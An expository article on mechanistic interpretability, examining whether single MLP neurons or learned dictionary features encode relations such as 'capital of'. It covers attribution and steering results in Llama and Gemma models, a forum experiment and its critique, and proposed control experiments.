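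A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Researchers call these directions features and hope that each corresponds to a single concept, unlike many individual neurons.

Arora and colleagues needed somewhat more neurons than autoencoder features to get the same scores on subject-verb agreement when they used integrated gradients, but RelP closed the gap. Their results in two Gemma 2 models were similar, though they make the weaker claim that neurons there are competitive with features.

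Rezaei Jafari and colleagues got a very different result on the same kind of task in Pythia-70M. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, while roughly 1,500 neurons were needed to explain half. Pythia-70M is much smaller and has no gated units, but the choice of unit may matter more, because Arora and colleagues say earlier comparisons of this kind used the coordinates of the MLP output as their "neurons".

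Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found a reason why neurons and learned features might perform alike. They studied 13 transcoders, which are learned dictionaries that imitate a whole MLP block. Some transcoder features had almost the same input and output directions as a single neuron, and in late layers these features made up over half of all feature activations. They also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. At most of the sizes they tried, more than half of the features that appeared in both transcoders were copies of neurons. Only 22,000 of the largest transcoder's million features recurred. The layer it imitated has 10,240 neurons, or 20,480 if positive and negative activations are counted separately.

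Learned features did outperform neurons on one test that matters for relations. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for detectors of 1,500 two-word phrases. The selected neurons separated text with the phrase from text without it almost perfectly, with an average score of 0.988 out of 1, but the text that activated such a neuron most strongly almost never contained the phrase. With transcoder features, the most strongly activating text contained the phrase for 75.6 per cent of phrases.

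"CEO of" is a two-word phrase too. A neuron could separate CEO prompts from other prompts well enough to rank near the top in a search like Liu and colleagues' while responding mainly to something else. Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that a neuron's strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as a transcoder feature's, but that the neuron became harder to interpret when they sampled from its whole activation range. Labels based on top examples have the same weakness here as in Geva and colleagues' work.

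### From a city to its state to the capital

Answering "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" requires two facts, (Dallas, state, Texas) and (Texas, capital, Austin). Arora and colleagues wrote 50 questions of this kind for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and traced the neurons behind each answer.

This time they used no comparison prompts and set a′ᵢ to zero, so the score became gradient times activation in the simplified model. They took y to be the sum of the five highest logits and kept neurons that contributed at least 0.5 per cent of it. Without a comparison prompt, neurons that fire on everything can score highly, and the team removed 12 of these by hand.

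For the Dallas question this left 257 neurons. A language model had written a description of each neuron based on the text that activates it. Arora and colleagues then read these descriptions, picked out 23 neurons whose descriptions were especially meaningful, and sorted them into six groups.

| Group | Neurons | What the descriptions mention |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 2 | mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
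| State | 6 | "state" in English and other languages; statehood |
| Texas | 2 | Texas |
| Capital | 6 | "capital" in English and other languages; Washington, D.C. |
| Say a capital | 4 | "capital", as the answer the model is about to give |
| Say Austin | 3 | words ending in "un", among others |

The result of the first step, from city to state, appears in the two Texas neurons, unit 10,965 in layer 6 and unit 3,093 in layer 21. To test the groups, the researchers multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. When they suppressed the Texas neurons, the model answered with the capital of a different state. This steering changed the model's top answer for every group except "state".

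This is good evidence that the model computes "Texas" as a step towards "Austin". It is much weaker evidence for relation neurons, because the Texas neurons are specific to one entity, and a question about Phoenix would presumably need neurons for Arizona. The best candidates for the relation "is in the state of" were the six state neurons, but they were the ones that made no difference to the top answer. Perhaps other neurons can replace them, or perhaps "Dallas" brings up Texas whatever the question is, in which case the model doesn't need the word "state" for this step.

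The six groups also cover only 23 of the circuit's 257 neurons, or 9 per cent. Arora and colleagues chose neurons whose descriptions made sense, so the other 234 may fit the explanation less well.

One neuron in the "say a capital" group, unit 8,079 in layer 23, comes closer to a relation neuron. Its description refers to the word "is" in sentences about state capitals. The team multiplied its activation by values from 0 to 2, in steps of 0.25, on all 50 questions. In most of them, scaling this neuron alone could change the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from Austin to Texas.

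The team had picked the neuron from the Dallas circuit, so the other states serve as held-out entities. The answers also differ, so the neuron isn't specific to Austin. Few other single-neuron results generalize this well across subjects and objects. But all the questions have the same wording and ask for the same relation, so the neuron might help with any question where the model has to name something about a state rather than the state itself.

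Arora and colleagues also ranked the connections between neurons. On the grammar task, they started from the top 1,000 neurons and kept about 100,000 connections. These preserved over 80 per cent of the model's performance, but are far too many to examine one by one. *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026) also reports that MLP neurons depend on neurons in other layers in a sparse, structured way.

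### An informal test on Gemma-2-2B

A researcher working alone studied a similar question in Gemma-2-2B and posted preliminary results on an online forum after about 20 hours of work. The results are still useful here because the ranking is simple and a reader's objection to it applies to much of this literature.

The main experiment used two prompts, "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" and the same sentence with San Francisco. The score for neuron i was

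δᵢ · ∂(logit of Sacramento − logit of Austin)/∂aᵢ

where δᵢ is the neuron's activation on the San Francisco prompt minus its activation on the Dallas prompt. This is ordinary attribution patching, without RelP's simplified model. The author then added δᵢ to the activations of the top neurons while the model read the Dallas prompt, to see whether it would answer "Sacramento".

An early attempt in layer 19 nearly put Sacramento ahead of Austin, raising its probability from 0.07 to 15.4 per cent and its logit from 6.15 below Austin's to 0.43 below. The gradient had predicted a gain of 7.70 in the logit difference, about a third more than the actual 5.71. In the summary, the author credits the change to a single neuron, number 270, but the detailed account describes changes at several token positions, with that neuron responsible for 70 to 80 per cent of the predicted effect.

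Later attempts used several layers at once and changed only the last token. Nine of 12 runs (75 per cent) moved the answer to Sacramento. As few as five neurons were enough when they came from layers 18 to 25, but neurons from layers 0 to 8 had almost no effect. The runs all used the same two prompts and varied settings such as the layers, the number of neurons and the size of the change. The 75 per cent is the share of settings that worked for one fact, so it doesn't estimate how often the method would work on new facts.

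The author also reports that many neurons have a steep gradient but a tiny δ, or a large δ but a tiny gradient, and that neither kind helps to transfer the answer. The design nearly guarantees this result, so it isn't a separate finding about how the model stores facts. The predicted effect is the gradient times δ, so a neuron with a gradient of 10 and a δ of 0.01 should move the output by about 0.1, and one with a gradient of 0.01 and a δ of 5 should move it by about 0.05. The formula's prediction was off by only a third, which is informative because the formula could have failed for such large changes.

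### The objection and the reply

A commenter on the post asked why any of this should be surprising, since even if the neurons were random, you would expect to find a small set with a large effect, especially after sorting by gradient. The commenter suggested making a specific claim instead, of the form "neuron X does thing Y".

A rough calculation supports the commenter. If the δs and gradients of Gemma-2-2B's 239,616 neurons were independent random numbers from a bell curve centred on zero, the largest product would still be about ten times the standard deviation of all the products. If the effects also added up, the top 100 neurons would move the output roughly 70 times as far as a typical random set of 100.

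The author compared the top neurons with random ones in a separate experiment on how the model begins its reply to an unsafe request. The top 100 neurons shifted the logit difference by 11.06 and random neurons shifted it by 0.05, a ratio of 221. This ratio is not decisive, because sorting produces a very large ratio even when there is nothing to find, and dividing by a number as close to zero as 0.05 inflates it further.

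The author replied that the ranking uses both the gradient and δ, which filters out neurons that affect the output but don't respond to the change of city. The author was more surprised that the selected neurons were easier to read. Their highest activation within a prompt averaged 7.95 standard deviations from the mean, compared with 4.13 for all neurons.

The first part of the reply is correct but doesn't answer the objection, because the random numbers above include a random δ. The second part is more interesting because the patching formula doesn't guarantee it, but it may also come from the selection. A neuron needs a strong activation on at least one of the two prompts to have a large δ, and neurons with strong activations at one token tend to have sharp peaks. The author found a correlation of 0.39 between the size of δ and the height of the peak.

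### Controls that could settle it

Random neurons are a weak baseline. A better comparison would pair each top neuron with a random one from the same layer that has about the same gradient, then shift both by the same amount in the direction that favours Sacramento. If the matched neurons moved the answer just as far, the experiment would only have found neurons that strongly affect the answer when shifted. To test the claim about readability, the comparison neurons should be matched on δ instead. If their peaks were as sharp as those of the top neurons, the gradient would add no information beyond δ.

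The author also ran a control that shuffled the changes (δs) among the neurons, and the effect nearly vanished. But the commenter objected to the sorting, so a fair control has to sort again after shuffling. An experimenter could shuffle the δs among all the neurons in a layer, multiply them by the gradients, sort again and insert the shuffled values into the new top five neurons. If the commenter is right, this would work about as well as the original.

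Testing the neurons on held-out entities would show whether they contribute to more than one fact. The experimenter would keep the list found with Dallas and San Francisco and use it to change an answer about Chicago into one about Miami. A neuron that helps select the capital of any state should pass this test, but neurons specific to Texas or California should fail.

Both prompts ask for a capital, so even a perfect result in this comparison wouldn't identify the relation. The comparison misses any neuron that represents only the relation, as in Kramár and colleagues' example with Barcelona and Beijing. The second prompt should keep Dallas and ask for something else, such as the state's governor.

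Suppressing unit 8,079 in Llama has already worked on capital questions for many states, but it also needs to be tested on questions about their governors, largest cities and official birds. If the model answered "Texas" to those as well, the neuron would be helping the model move from a state to any of its attributes. If the model still named governors correctly and failed only on capitals, that would be strong evidence that the neuron serves the relation "capital of".
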